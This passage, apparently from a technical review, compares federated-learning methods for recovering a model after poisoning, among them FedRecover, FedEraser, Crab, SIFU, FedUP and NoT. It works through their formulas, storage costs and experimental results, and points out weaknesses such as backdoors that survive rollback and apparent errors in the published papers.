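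$$T_w+T_f+\left\lfloor\frac{T-T_w-T_f}{T_c}\right\rfloor=20+5+\left\lfloor\frac{1975}{10}\right\rfloor=222$$

for the 2,000-round digit experiment (the brackets mean rounding down). Each participant avoids 1,778 rounds of work, or 88.9%. In total, the 80 honest participants compute about 17,800 new updates instead of 160,000. Periodic correction accounts for 197 of the 222 rounds, so its interval largely determines the saving. A correction every 20 rounds would raise the saving to about 94%, but Cao and colleagues found that the error rate starts to climb once the interval becomes too long, and they recommend about 10.

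Cao and colleagues tested how much the estimates contribute by running only the 222 exact rounds. The error rate on the digits was then between 52% and 68%, compared with 5% to 10% for the full method. At the small learning rate in these experiments, 222 ordinary rounds are too few to train the model, so the estimates must account for much of the progress.

### How well FedRecover matched retraining

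The main experiments used the same four datasets and two attacks as the replay test, with the plain average, the median and the trimmed mean as aggregation rules. The motion dataset had 30 participants, each a smartphone user, and the other three datasets had 100 participants each. By default, 20% of participants were malicious. They attacked in every round and knew all of the honest participants' data and the aggregation rule.

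In all these combinations, the recovered models had error rates and attack success rates similar to those of retrained models. In a harder test on the digits, 40 of the 100 participants were attackers, and the trimmed mean discarded only 20 values from each end. The backdoor reached an attack success rate of 1.00. FedRecover and retraining both reduced this to 0.01, with a test error rate of 0.07, and FedRecover saved participants 88% of the work.

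In the backdoor experiment, every participant saved between 88.5% and 88.9% of the retraining work, so the remaining work was shared evenly. After untargeted attacks, more heterogeneous data reduced the saving because more estimates exceeded the threshold and triggered exact updates.

These strong results come from small networks. The image models had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and the other models had one or two hidden layers. Each participant also processed only one batch of data per round, so its update was close to the gradient that the estimation formula assumes. In many federated systems, participants take dozens of local steps before reporting. Each update then combines gradients computed at many different parameter values, and the formula describes it only roughly.

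### Why the error bound does not cover neural networks

Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the recovered model can drift from the retrained one, $w_t$. They assume plain averaging, a perfect list of attackers and no abnormality fixing. If no estimated gradient is wrong by more than $M$, and the curvature of the loss is at least $\mu$ in every direction, then

$$\lVert\hat w_t-w_t\rVert\le q^t\lVert\hat w_0-w_0\rVert+\frac{1-q^t}{1-q}\,\eta M,\qquad q=\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}$$

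where the learning rate $\eta$ must be small enough for the loss in question. The first term is zero if both models start from the same parameters. The second adds up the estimation errors. Each round contributes at most $\eta M$, and the curvature shrinks whatever earlier rounds left behind by the factor $q$. Since $q$ is below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds $2M/\mu$. If the estimates are exact, as in the one-parameter example, $M$ is zero and the two models coincide.

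The argument requires strong convexity ($\mu>0$), which implies that the loss has a single lowest point. A neural network's loss has several equally low points, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the model's outputs. Somewhere between these points, the loss must be flat or curve downwards. With $\mu=0$, the factor $q$ equals 1 and the bound grows by $\eta M$ every round, without limit. Where the loss curves downwards, errors can grow even faster.

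Cao and colleagues assume that $M$ is finite but don't calculate it, and the number of exact rounds affects the bound only through its unknown effect on $M$. An operator therefore cannot use the theorem to decide how often to correct the model. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimation formula requires a gradient that changes smoothly. Their network for the motion data used ReLU units, which break this condition because they have a sharp corner at zero. For neural networks, the case for FedRecover rests on the experiments and on the safeguards that the theorem mostly leaves out.

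### Storing every update

FedRecover moves much of the cost of recovery from the participants to the server, which must keep every update in case it ever needs them. With 100 participants, 2,000 rounds and a model of a million parameters at four bytes each, the total is

$$100\times2{,}000\times1{,}000{,}000\times4\text{ bytes}=800\text{ GB}$$

The 2,000 global models add only 8 GB. For a model with a billion parameters, which is small for a language model, the updates take up 800 TB.

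Cao and colleagues needed at most 200 GB of storage for their experiments. They estimate about 100 TB for a million participants who each take part in 100 rounds of training ResNet-20, a small image network. They consider this acceptable for a modern data centre because ordinary hard drives are sufficient. That is reasonable for ResNet-20, but the requirement grows in proportion to the model's size, and an operator has to pay for the storage throughout training even if no attack happens.

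Keeping only every second round halves the number of updates FedEraser stores. It could store far less, because the calibration formula, when applied to whole updates, uses only the length of each stored update, which is a single number. In the same example, storing the lengths for every round would take less than a megabyte, plus 400 MB for the full updates of the first round. Liu and colleagues nevertheless store complete updates and describe their method as trading server storage for time. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents Crab, a method that saves space by keeping only the rounds and participants that changed the model most.

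The archive is also a privacy risk, because individual updates can reveal information about the data they were computed from, and anyone who broke into the server after training would find the complete record. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave it for future work. Secure aggregation would rule out both methods, as it does replay and subtraction.

The server may need less computation than the paper suggests. The paper states that the computation for one estimate grows with the square of the number of parameters, which would make large models impractical. But the L-BFGS procedure it gives never forms the full Hessian, and its computation grows only linearly with the number of parameters. The server still has to run this procedure for almost every participant in almost every round.

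### How later studies score the two methods

Researchers who propose newer recovery methods usually include FedEraser and FedRecover as baselines, and both perform worse in these comparisons than in their original papers. Zhao and colleagues tested both on the handwritten digits in their default set-up, with identically distributed data and 200 rounds of training.

| Method | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Time | Accuracy after backdoor | Attack success rate | Time |
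|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 790 s | 90.4% | 0.5% | 744 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 490 s | 91.8% | 1.1% | 490 s |
| Retraining from scratch | 97.8% | 406 s | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 s |

Both methods removed the backdoor almost completely, but they took longer than retraining and produced less accurate models, so an operator with these results would retrain instead.

Zhao and colleagues measured the total running time of a simulation of the whole system, while Cao and colleagues counted only the participants' work. With FedRecover's default settings, participants would compute exact updates in about 42 of the 200 rounds, so most of the 790 seconds probably went on the server's estimates. In a real network of phones, the server is much faster than the participants and each exchange takes time, so FedRecover could still finish first. FedEraser's result is harder to explain. Liu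 and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.8 on the same dataset, but half of their expected gain came from skipping every second round, and Zhao and colleagues state that the method has to run for as many rounds as the original training.

The loss of accuracy may also reflect the set-up. Participants went through their local data five times per round and used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, so their updates were much further from single gradients than those in the experiments of Cao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues also had a competing method to promote, and they kept the baselines' default settings instead of tuning them for this task. Still, an operator who applied FedRecover to an existing system might well keep the defaults too.

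Zhao and colleagues also used membership inference to test whether the rebuilt models still contained traces of the attackers' data. Guessing would give a success rate of 50%. After the untargeted attack, the success rate was 48.3% for the retrained model, 58.2% for FedRecover and 69.3% for FedEraser. FedEraser's calibration seems to have left more traces of the removed participants' data than the original tests by Liu and colleagues suggested.

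Cai, Gu and Lei (2025), in *Defending Federated Learning System from Poisoning Attacks via Efficient Unlearning*, rank the two methods in the opposite order. Their tests used images of digits and clothing, with 50 participants, 20% or 40% of them attackers. After untargeted attacks, FedRecover was more accurate than FedEraser and took less time, and both were faster than retraining. They describe the accuracy of plain replay as unstable. FedEraser's recovery time fluctuated somewhat after targeted attacks, which they attribute to its repeated rounds of new training.

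SlideFU, Cai and colleagues' own method, also uses calibration but needs much less new training. The server goes back to the start of a short window, three rounds by default, and collects one set of new updates. For each remaining round, it reuses these updates, rescaled to the sizes of the stored ones, so the direction always comes from that single round of new training. This is fast, but it only makes sense over a few rounds, and it cannot remove an attack that began before the window. Cai and colleagues also wrongly treat p-values above 0.05 as proof that their results are stable, when such values show only that the tests did not detect a difference.

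The length of training may explain part of the disagreement between studies. FedRecover's warm-up and final tuning take 25 rounds regardless of how long training lasts. With default settings, exact rounds make up 11% of a 2,000-round rebuild, 21% of a 200-round one and 54% of the 50 rounds that Cai and colleagues used. FedRecover could have saved little in the short retraining runs of Romandini and colleagues, and in the shortest, the warm-up alone would have lasted longer than the retraining. The method suits systems that train for many short rounds and offers much less to, for example, a consortium of hospitals that trains for a few long ones.

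### When participants report at different times

Both methods assume that every participant in a round starts from the same global model. But many real systems use *asynchronous* training, in which the server doesn't wait for slow devices. A phone may send an update computed from a model several rounds old, and the server combines it with newer updates. This complicates recovery, because the server can correct a stored update properly only if it knows which model the update started from.

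*FedHAN*, by Wang, Ye and colleagues, adapts FedRecover's approach to this setting. The server updates the global model as soon as a fixed number of reports arrives. It keeps the latest update from every participant and gives older ones less weight. Weaker devices train only part of the network, and the server fills in the missing values from their earlier updates. Once the server detects attackers, it removes them, goes back a set number of rounds and rebuilds from there. As in FedRecover, participants send exact updates at the start and at regular intervals, and the server estimates the others with L-BFGS.

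The paper's estimation formula measures distance from the current round's global model, even though a stored update may come from an older global model or consist partly of filled-in values. This mismatch adds an error that FedRecover does not have and that probably grows with the delay. Wang and colleagues prove results about training and detection but give no bound for the recovered model.

The recovery experiments used 50 participants, 5 to 20 of them malicious, and a server that waited for 20 updates per round. Detection occurred in round 50, and the methods were compared in round 60. The reported recovery accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher than with leading alternatives, including FedEraser and Crab, but the comparison did not include FedRecover. Comparing methods only ten rounds after detection may favour one that starts from a partly trained model over one that goes back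 to the beginning.

The attack success rate after recovery was still about 12.7%. Cao and colleagues reached 1% on the digits, but they used synchronous training and a full-length rebuild, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Part of the remaining rate may be ordinary error, or the backdoor may have survived in the rebuild's starting model, which Wang and colleagues assume to be clean.

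## How far back does the server have to go?

FedEraser and FedRecover both go back to the initial model. If an attack began in round 1,500 of 2,000, this discards the 1,499 rounds of honest training before it. *Rollback* means returning to a later saved model and continuing from there with the trusted subset, so the participants have fewer rounds to repeat.

The latest model the server can safely return to is the last one saved before the attack began, but the server rarely knows which one that is. Detection takes several rounds, and an attacker can behave normally for a long time before attacking. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* presents a method that looks for malicious clients after training, when the attack may have begun before any of the saved models.

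Restarting too late is especially dangerous after a backdoor attack. Suppose the attacker in the two-parameter example joins in round 6 and the server detects the attack after round 15. The model saved after round 5 is clean, but in the one saved after round 8, $w$ is too high and the backdoor parameter $v$ is 3. Clean training from the round 8 model would correct $w$ but not $v$.

### What Crab stores

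Jiang, Shen and colleagues designed Crab to choose the restart point by measuring how far the removed participants had moved each saved model. They released a preprint in 2024 and published the journal version, *Toward Efficient and Certified Recovery From Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, in 2025.

In the preprint's version, the server first holds everything in a temporary buffer until the global model's loss has fallen by 10%. It then measures how much the model changed in each buffered round:

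$$\mathcal D(M_i,M_{i+1})=\sum p(M_i)\log\frac{p(M_i)}{p(M_{i+1})}$$

$M_i$ and $M_{i+1}$ are successive global models, and $p(M)$ is the probability distribution that model $M$ gives on the training data. If one model assigns an image a 90% probability of being a 7 and a 10% probability of being a 1, and the next assigns 60% and 40%, the result for that image is 0.23. Two identical models give 0. The server keeps the 60% of rounds with the largest changes and deletes the rest. A real federated server has no access to the training data, so it would need a small dataset of its own for this step.

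For each round it keeps, the server scores every participant $c$ by how closely the direction of its update $g^c$ matches that of the combined update $G$:

$$\mathcal T(g^c,G)=\frac{\langle g^c,G\rangle}{\lVert g^c\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert}$$

The numerator is the scalar product of the two updates. The score is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The server stores the updates of the 70% of participants with the highest scores.

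Crab keeps 70% of the updates from 60% of the rounds, which is 42% of a full log, or 336 GB instead of the 800 GB calculated for FedRecover. FedEraser keeps half of the log, so Crab saves only slightly more. Crab also needs space for its buffer, which may have to hold hundreds of rounds late in training, when a 10% fall in the loss can take that long.

Under a strong attack, scoring by direction can rank the attacker above the honest participants. In round 2 of the one-parameter example, the attacker's +12 outweighs the honest −1.5 and −0.5, so the combined update is positive. The attacker scores 1 and both honest participants score −1. The server would store the attacker's update first, although recovery needs the honest ones.

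### How Crab picks the restart point

Once a detector has named the attackers, the server works out how much they influenced each saved model. Let $C_j$ be the participants whose updates it stored in the $j$-th stored round, and $C_j^-$ the same group without the attackers. The influence of a group is

$$\mathcal I(C_j)=\sum_{c\in C_j}\frac{|D_c|}{|D_{C_j}|}\left(g_j^c-G_{j-1}\right)$$

where $|D_c|$ is the number of examples participant $c$ holds, $|D_{C_j}|$ is the group's total, and $G_{j-1}$ is the combined update of the previous stored round. The *sensitivity* of a saved model adds up the difference the attackers made in each stored round so far:

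$$\mathcal S_j=\sum_{k=1}^{j}\lVert\mathcal I(C_k)-\mathcal I(C_k^-)\rVert$$

$G_{k-1}$ cancels in the subtraction, so each term is simply the distance between the average update with the attackers and the average without them. The server compares this total with a fraction $\beta$ of the honest participants' accumulated influence and takes the latest model that passes:

$$\Phi_j=\beta\sum_{k=1}^{j}\lVert\mathcal I(C_k^-)\rVert,\qquad j^*=\max\{\,j:\mathcal S_j\le\Phi_j\,\}$$

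The preprint omits the length bars in $\Phi_j$, but the formula needs them to avoid comparing a number with a vector. The default $\beta$ is 0.3. Suppose the honest influence is 1 in each of three stored rounds and the attackers shift the average by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The sensitivities are 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2, and the thresholds are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, so the server restarts from the second model.

From there, honest participants train again in each remaining stored round, and the server calibrates their updates as in FedEraser.

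The rule favours a patient or quiet attacker because its threshold grows with the length of honest training. After 100 clean stored rounds with an honest influence of 1 each, the threshold is 30. An attacker who then shifts the average by 1 per round, as much as all honest participants together, would pass the test for 42 rounds, and the server would restart from a model well into the attack.

The server also counts an attacker's influence as zero in any round where it didn't store that attacker's update, even though the update went into the model. Jiang and colleagues infer that the attacker's contribution in such a round was negligible, but these contributions can add up. Suppose 18 honest participants each raise $w$ by 1 per round while two attackers each raise $v$ by 1. The honest updates score 0.99 and the attackers' 0.11, so the 14 updates that the server stores are all honest. The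 sensitivity stays at zero throughout training, while $v$ climbs by 0.1 per round. Crab would then select the last saved model and run no recovery rounds.

### Most of the training still has to be redone

Jiang and colleagues simulated 20 participants over 40 rounds on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10), with 10%, 25% or 50% of participants malicious. In the backdoor attack, a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the bottom right corner of an image triggered the label 0. In the untargeted attack, malicious participants added noise to a tenth of the model's parameters or replaced them with random numbers.

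When half the participants planted the backdoor, accuracy on the digits fell to 46.7%. Crab restored it to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining from scratch. Crab reached 79.0% on clothing and 46.6% on photographs, well above FedRecover. After the untargeted attack, it reached 89.4% on digits, 87.7% on clothing and 63.1% on photographs. The attack success rate after recovery was around 10% on all three datasets. A clean model would score about the same, because a tenth of the test images already belong to class 0 and the researchers did not exclude them.

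This backdoor was unusually easy to notice because it halved the model's ordinary accuracy on the digits. An attack that changes the model this much also produces a high sensitivity, so the experiment provides little evidence about how Crab would handle a backdoor that leaves accuracy intact.

The running times per recovery round, in seconds, were:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
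| Crab | 0.68 | 4.68 | 11.64 |
| Retraining | 1.47 | 7.25 | 12.14 |
| FedEraser | 1.56 | 5.51 | 12.06 |
| FedRecover | 2.67 | 8.93 | 15.14 |

Crab also ran fewer rounds than retraining, mainly because it skipped the 40% of rounds that the server had not stored. Rollback saved few rounds because the server restarted from rounds 5 to 7 with few attackers and from round 2 or 3 with 50% attackers, so recovery covered 33 to 38 of the original 40 rounds. If the stored rounds are spread evenly, Crab needs about 20 to 23 recovery rounds, compared with 24 from the initial model. An operator could remove any doubt about the restart point by starting from the initial model, which would add one to four rounds.

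Rollback would save far more in a long training run with a late attack, but Jiang and colleagues did not report such a test. In their experiments, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 80.5%. At 0.9, accuracy fluctuated and clearly declined, which they attribute to triggers already present in the restart model. They could choose 0.3 because they had launched the attack themselves and could compare outcomes, but an operator facing an unknown attack cannot tune $\beta$ this way.

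### What "certified" means

Crab's name stands for "Certified Recovery from poisoning Attack". The certificate is a bound on the distance between the recovered model $\tilde M_r$, after $r$ recovery rounds, and a retrained model $M_\tau$, after a corresponding number $\tau$ of ordinary rounds:

$$\lVert\tilde M_r-M_\tau\rVert\le\sqrt{\eta\left[\left(F(\tilde M_0)-F(M^*)\right)(r+\tau)+\frac{L}{2}\eta^2G^2\left(r\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\check\sigma_k^2+\tau\right)\right]}$$

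Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $F$ is the loss, $\tilde M_0$ is the starting model and $M^*$ is the best possible model. $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient can change, and $\check\sigma_k$ measures how much calibration rescales the updates in round $k$. $G$, which earlier stood for the combined update, now bounds the size of the gradient.

The bound is loose because the proof adds together the maximum distances the two models can travel from the starting point. This sum would be a valid limit even if the models moved in opposite directions, and it grows with every round. The last step also contains two slips. It replaces a sum of two square roots with the square root of the sum, which is smaller (3 + 4 is 7, but the root of 9 + 16 is 5), and it drops a factor of $\tau$ from one term. Correcting these slips would make the bound even larger.

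The choice of starting point matters more than either slip. In the proof, the "train-from-scratch" model also starts from $\tilde M_0$, the rollback model. If that model contains a backdoor, both models start with it, and the distance between them does not show whether it is there. The theorem therefore compares two ways of continuing from the restart point but does not show that the restart point is clean.

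In other unlearning research, "certified" has a stricter meaning. Unlike Crab, which adds no noise, *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) combines a distance bound with random noise of matching size, so that the resulting model is statistically hard to distinguish from one trained without the deleted data.

### A small change can carry a backdoor

Crab is based on the idea that a model "not significantly affected" by the attackers is safe to restart from. That is plausible for untargeted damage, which clean training tends to repair, but the size of the change is a poor guide to whether a model contains a backdoor. In the digit images, the corner pixels are almost always black. If the software encodes black as 0, the weights attached to those pixels have no effect on ordinary digits, and clean training hardly changes them. An attacker who raises only these weights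 can make a white square in the corner strongly affect the model's prediction while changing the model very little overall.

Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2022), in *SIFU*, developed an earlier rollback rule, which Jiang and colleagues cite, that deals with this problem by adding noise. In each round $s$, the server records $\Delta_c^s$, the distance between the combined update with participant $c$ and without it. The bound on that participant's effect after $n$ rounds is

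$$\Psi(n,c)=\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}B^{(n-s-1)K}\,\Delta_c^s$$

where $K$ is the number of local training steps per round and $B$ describes how later training changes an earlier difference. The server returns to the latest model for which $\Psi$ is below a chosen limit, adds random noise in proportion to that limit, and continues with the remaining participants.

The noise gives a guarantee about every property of the model, including whether it has a working backdoor. Two parameters, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, set the guarantee's strength. If a model trained without participant $c$ would have the property with probability $p$, the noisy model has it with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}p+\delta$. With $\varepsilon=1$, a 1% chance rises to at most about 2.7% plus $\delta$. The hidden corner weights lose their advantage because the noise hides any change of that length, anywhere in the model.

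For neural networks, however, the guarantee is hard to obtain. $B$ is below 1 only for strongly convex losses, where old differences shrink over time. For non-convex losses it exceeds 1, so small early differences can grow. With $B=1.01$ and five local steps per round, a difference from 100 rounds ago is multiplied by about 145. Fraboni and colleagues set $B$ to 1 even for neural networks and justify this only by experiment, so the theorem does not certify those models.

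The rule also bounds each removed participant's effect separately. For a group, the server uses the largest of these bounds rather than bounding the group's combined effect. This suits users who independently ask to have their data removed, but colluding attackers could each stay under the limit while their combined effect exceeds it.

In one test, Fraboni and colleagues marked each participant's images by setting ten pixels to the maximum value, then removed 30 of 100 participants in three batches. On the datasets with convolutional networks, SIFU offered the best combination of forgetting and speed. Adding noise to the final model without rolling back failed on the harder photographs because training could not recover from the amount of noise needed. These results support rolling back to reduce the noise, but the experiments removed ordinary participants, not attackers, so they do not measure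 how well rollback removes a deliberate backdoor.

### Recovering one window at a time

Frequent checks would limit how far back the server has to go. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) divide training into windows of ten rounds. If the detector finds attackers in a window, the server excludes them and rebuilds that window before training continues. It uses FedRecover's method on a smaller scale, with exact updates in the first two rounds, the last two, and every third round in between. By the formula given earlier for FedRecover, about six of the ten rounds are exact.

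A server that trusted this scheme could delete older updates, and keeping just ten rounds would shrink the 800 GB log to 4 GB. But the server could not then rebuild earlier windows if a detector later found an attacker it had missed.

On the handwritten digits, with 15% of participants malicious, recovery took about 0.8 minutes, compared with 3.1 for retraining. With 35% malicious, recovery took 2.5 minutes if the attack began in round 1 and 0.8 if it began in round 30. The largest speedup is therefore about fourfold, less than the minimum of twentyfold claimed in the abstract. Accuracy returned to between 89% and 93% in these tests, close to its level before the attack.

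Some of the attackers had flipped labels to cause particular errors, but Shaaban and colleagues do not report the attack success rate after recovery. Their server also treats every window without an alarm as clean. If an attacker goes undetected in one window and is caught in the next, the rebuild starts from a model the attacker has already altered.

### Going back to before the attacker joined

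If the server records when each participant takes part, it can return to a model saved before the poisoned participant first joined. That participant cannot have influenced the saved model, so the server doesn't need to estimate when the attack began. *FL-NDR* (Pillai and Mathivanan, 2026) uses this rule in a system where separate parts of a computer network jointly train a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. When the server identifies a poisoned participant, it rolls back the model and at the same time blocks traffic from that part of the network.

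The rule is safe if the list of attackers is complete, but it often means restarting from the initial model. In a consortium where everyone takes part in every round, that is the only model from before the attacker joined. Selecting participants at random helps little when there are many attackers. If 20 of 100 participants are attackers and the server picks ten per round, the chance that the first round includes no attacker is under 10%.

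Pillai and Mathivanan tested a favourable case, with one attacker among ten participants and three participants selected per round. The attacker first took part in round 3 and began flipping half of its labels in round 5, when the detector caught it. The server then rolled the model back to round 2. Accuracy recovered to 98.8% when the server excluded the attacker, compared with 98.6% in a run without an attack, but reached only 93.6% when the attacker could still be selected. Retraining from scratch without the attacker gave 93.7%.

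That last figure is hard to believe, because the clean run also started from scratch and had only one more honest participant, with similar data. The reported counts suggest a scoring error. The test data contain 36,082 attack records in the clean run and the best recovery, but 37,195 in the other four runs. Flipping half of the attacker's labels would produce almost exactly this difference and would account for nearly all of the roughly 4,600 to 4,700 extra errors in those runs. The researchers therefore probably scored those four runs against corrupted labels. If so, the poisoning may have done little harm, and the five-point gain does not measure the value of the rollback.

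## Can the poisoned model be repaired without a stored history?

Replay, FedRecover and rollback all need an archive that the server started building before anyone suspected an attack. A server without one has only the current global model and the local models from the latest round. It can exclude the attackers and continue training, but a backdoor often survives the further training.

Several newer methods therefore deliberately disturb the weights that seem to carry the attack, then use clean training to restore whatever the ordinary task needs. In the two-parameter example, if the server sets both $w$ and $v$ to 0, clean training brings $w$ back towards 3 and leaves $v$ at 0. In a model this small, that is the same as starting again. In a network with millions of weights, these methods aim to disturb only a small share of them and keep most of what the model has learned from the clean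 participants.

### Pruning the weights in dispute

FedUP, a method by Romandini and colleagues, prunes the model, which means it sets selected weights to zero. Pruning usually shrinks a network by removing the least important weights, but FedUP removes influential weights on which attackers and clean participants disagree. Once a detector has identified the attackers, the repair has six steps.

1. The server averages the clean participants' local models from the last round, and separately averages the attackers' models.
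2. For each weight, it squares the difference between the two averages.
3. It multiplies the result by the weight's value in the global model from which the round started.
4. In each layer, it selects a fixed share of the weights, those with the highest scores.
5. It sets these weights to zero in the clean average, but only in convolutional and dense (fully connected) layers, because pruning every layer would destabilise the network.
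6. The clean participants train the result for a few ordinary rounds.

If $m_j$ is the attackers' average for weight $j$, $b_j$ the clean average and $g_j$ the value in the global model, the score is

$$s_j=(m_j-b_j)^2\,g_j$$

Suppose a weight is 0.5 in the global model, 0.4 in the clean average and 0.9 in the attackers' average. Its score is (0.9 − 0.4)² × 0.5 = 0.125. For another weight, the three values are 0.05, 0 and 0.6, so its score is (0.6 − 0)² × 0.05 = 0.018. The two averages differ more for the second weight, but FedUP prunes the first one earlier because it is larger in the global model, and large weights usually affect the output more.

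The published algorithm multiplies by the signed value of $g_j$, so every negative weight would get a negative score and fall to the bottom of the ranking. The accompanying text refers to high-magnitude weights, so Romandini and colleagues probably meant the absolute value.

The parameter with the highest score does not always carry the backdoor. In round 2 of the two-parameter example, the attacker's local model has $w=17$ and $v=4$, the clean average has $w=4$ and $v=1$, and the global model had $w=5$ and $v=1$. The scores are 845 for $w$ and 9 for $v$. A server that pruned only the higher-scoring parameter would reset $w$, which clean training would have repaired anyway, and leave the backdoor in place.

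The method also depends on what the attackers did in the last round. If they behaved honestly in that round, or the server didn't select them for it, their models would contain little or no trace of the attack. The experiments don't test this case because detection always happens in a round when the attackers are active.

### How much to prune

Pruning too little leaves the attack in the model, and pruning too much destroys useful knowledge. Romandini and colleagues recommend pruning about 10% when participants hold similar data and about 5% when their data differ.

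When participants have similar data, honest updates resemble each other, so a large disagreement is more likely to come from an attacker. If the server zeroes a useful weight by mistake, many participants have the data to restore it. But clean training removes a backdoor more slowly when all the updates are alike, so the repair depends more on pruning. When their data differ, honest participants disagree, and a pruned weight may hold something that only one of them has the data to restore.

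A formula turns this advice into a number. If $c$ is the average cosine similarity between participants' last layers (1 means that they point in the same direction), the share to prune is

$$P=0.01+0.14\,z^5,\qquad z=\frac{c-0.5}{0.5}$$

Romandini and colleagues measured similarities of 0.99 and 0.89. The second gives 5.0%, as they report, but the first gives 13.7%, not 10%.

Romandini and colleagues' main results use the best share found for each setting rather than the formula. That share is between 10% and 12% for similar data and between 3% and 6% for heterogeneous data. Finding it requires measuring how well the attack still works, which an operator who doesn't know the trigger cannot do. The researchers report that using a slightly different share usually adds only a few rounds.

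### What FedUP achieved

The experiments used 5, 10 or 20 participants, with 30% to just under 50% of them malicious. In the label-flipping attack, each attacker swapped a tenth of its labels between classes that the model already tended to confuse. The experiments tested this attack on small networks for photographs (CIFAR-10) and clothing images (Fashion-MNIST). In the backdoor attack, tested on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, ResNet-18, each attacker put a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in a tenth of its images.

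The table gives four of the CIFAR-10 results, with accuracies in per cent. Accuracy on malicious data is how often the model gives the attackers' labels, so a successful repair lowers it to the retrained model's level.

| Attack and data | Attackers | Test accuracy, before → after | Accuracy on malicious data, before → after | Same, retrained model | Recovery rounds | Retraining rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
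| Label flipping, similar | 3 of 10 | 79 → 77 | 51 → 2 | 3 | 1 | 26 |
| Label flipping, heterogeneous | 6 of 20 | 79 → 77 | 37 → 11 | 11 | 4 | 75 |
| Backdoor, similar | 9 of 20 | 75 → 74 | 93 → 3 | 2 | 3 | 37 |
| Backdoor, heterogeneous | 9 of 20 | 73 → 71 | 90 → 3 | 2 | 2 | 47 |

On malicious data, FedUP came within two percentage points of retraining in all four cases, using a small fraction of the rounds. Pruning random weights instead left part of the backdoor. Pruning the attackers' largest weights, without comparing them with the clean average, removed the backdoor, but accuracy usually took 8 to 10 rounds to recover.

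Romandini and colleagues also propose an upper limit on the number of recovery rounds, calculated by multiplying the number of retraining rounds by the share pruned and rounding up. Recovery exceeded this limit in the second row of the table, although they state that it holds in all cases. Three per cent of 75 is 2.25, so the limit is 3 rounds, but recovery took 4. In nine of the other 14 heterogeneous settings, recovery took exactly as many rounds as the limit allows. The limit is an unproven rule of thumb, and using it requires an estimate of how long retraining would take.

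A theorem in the same paper states that FedUP removes the attackers' influence as long as they are a minority. Its proof assumes that a clean majority makes detection succeed and that the most disputed weights carry the attack. It gives no bound on how much of a backdoor could remain, so the evidence that FedUP works comes from the experiments.

### Reversing a whole layer

*NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025) disturbs the model without looking for the attackers' weights. The server multiplies every weight in one layer, usually the first, by −1, and the remaining participants continue training. The server needs no stored updates or individual local models, so the method would work under secure aggregation. However, the server still needs to know whom to exclude from the later training.

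Reversing the signs breaks the connection between layers, because the later layers were trained on the original signals. But the first layer still contains useful information. For example, a filter that detected edges still detects them, with the sign of its output reversed. Where a layer's output passes through an odd function such as tanh, for which $\tanh(-x)=-\tanh(x)$, the next layer could undo the change exactly by reversing the signs of its own weights. This makes recovery faster than starting from random weights. The proof does not cover ReLU units, which turn every negative value into zero, and Khalil and colleagues only conjecture that something similar holds for them.

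That exact correction would also restore the backdoor, so the method relies on clean training to find a different solution that restores performance on the ordinary task but not the response to the trigger.

Khalil and colleagues explain the need for a strong disturbance with a lower bound on training time. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the model's loss on the data to keep and its loss on the data to forget. If training follows the gradient without noise, widening the gap from $\delta_0$ to $\delta_t$ takes at least

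$$t\ge\frac{(\delta_t-\delta_0)^2}{L^2\,|F_0-F_t|}$$

where $F_0$ and $F_t$ are the losses on the retained data before and after, and $L$ limits how quickly the gap can change as the weights move. Ordinary continued training starts from a finished model, so $F_0-F_t$ is close to zero and the required time is long. Reversing a layer raises $F_0$ and removes this obstacle. However, a lower bound shows only that fast forgetting is possible after a disturbance. It doesn't show that it will happen.

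The backdoor test had ten participants, one of which added a trigger to 80% of its images and relabelled them as aeroplanes. The model was a vision transformer trained on photographs of 101 kinds of object. After the repair, accuracy on the attacker's data was 15.6%, compared with 15.7% for a retrained model and 23.2% for continued clean training. These are not pure attack success rates. If they cover all the attacker's images, as in the paper's other tests, the unaltered fifth would contribute about 10 points, because the models classify about 48% of ordinary test images correctly.

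The repair used about 19% less communication than retraining. When Khalil and colleagues removed an honest participant from the same kind of model, the method used about 54% less, so the backdoor made the reduction much smaller. FCU, another method they tested, matched the retrained model about as well and used 40% less communication, but it needs the data to be forgotten, which an attacker has no reason to supply.

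Romandini and colleagues re-implemented weight negation and compared it with FedUP on the photograph backdoors. Both removed the attack. Negation took 5 to 15 rounds with similar data and 12 to 20 with heterogeneous data, where it sometimes failed to restore the original accuracy. FedUP took 1 to 3 rounds. Romandini and colleagues invented FedUP, so the comparison may favour it, but it is plausible that FedUP is faster, since negation disrupts a whole layer and FedUP a few per cent of the weights. An operator who cannot see individual local models would still have to use negation.

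### Adversarial updates

Federated Adversarial Unlearning (FAUN), which Zhao and colleagues compared with FedEraser and FedRecover, requires a short history, the attackers' last ten updates. The server doesn't know in advance who the attackers are, so it has to keep ten rounds of everyone's updates, which is still far less than FedRecover's archive. The server also needs a small set of clean *proxy data*, whose size Zhao and colleagues do not state.

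For each attacker, the server averages the ten updates to get $\bar g$. It then searches for a small extra change $\delta$ that makes the model $\hat w-\bar g-\delta$ as bad as possible on the proxy data. The sum $\bar g+\delta$ is the adversarial update, and the server averages these sums over all attackers to get $\bar g^*$. In each of the first ten recovery rounds, it combines the clean participants' training with this term:

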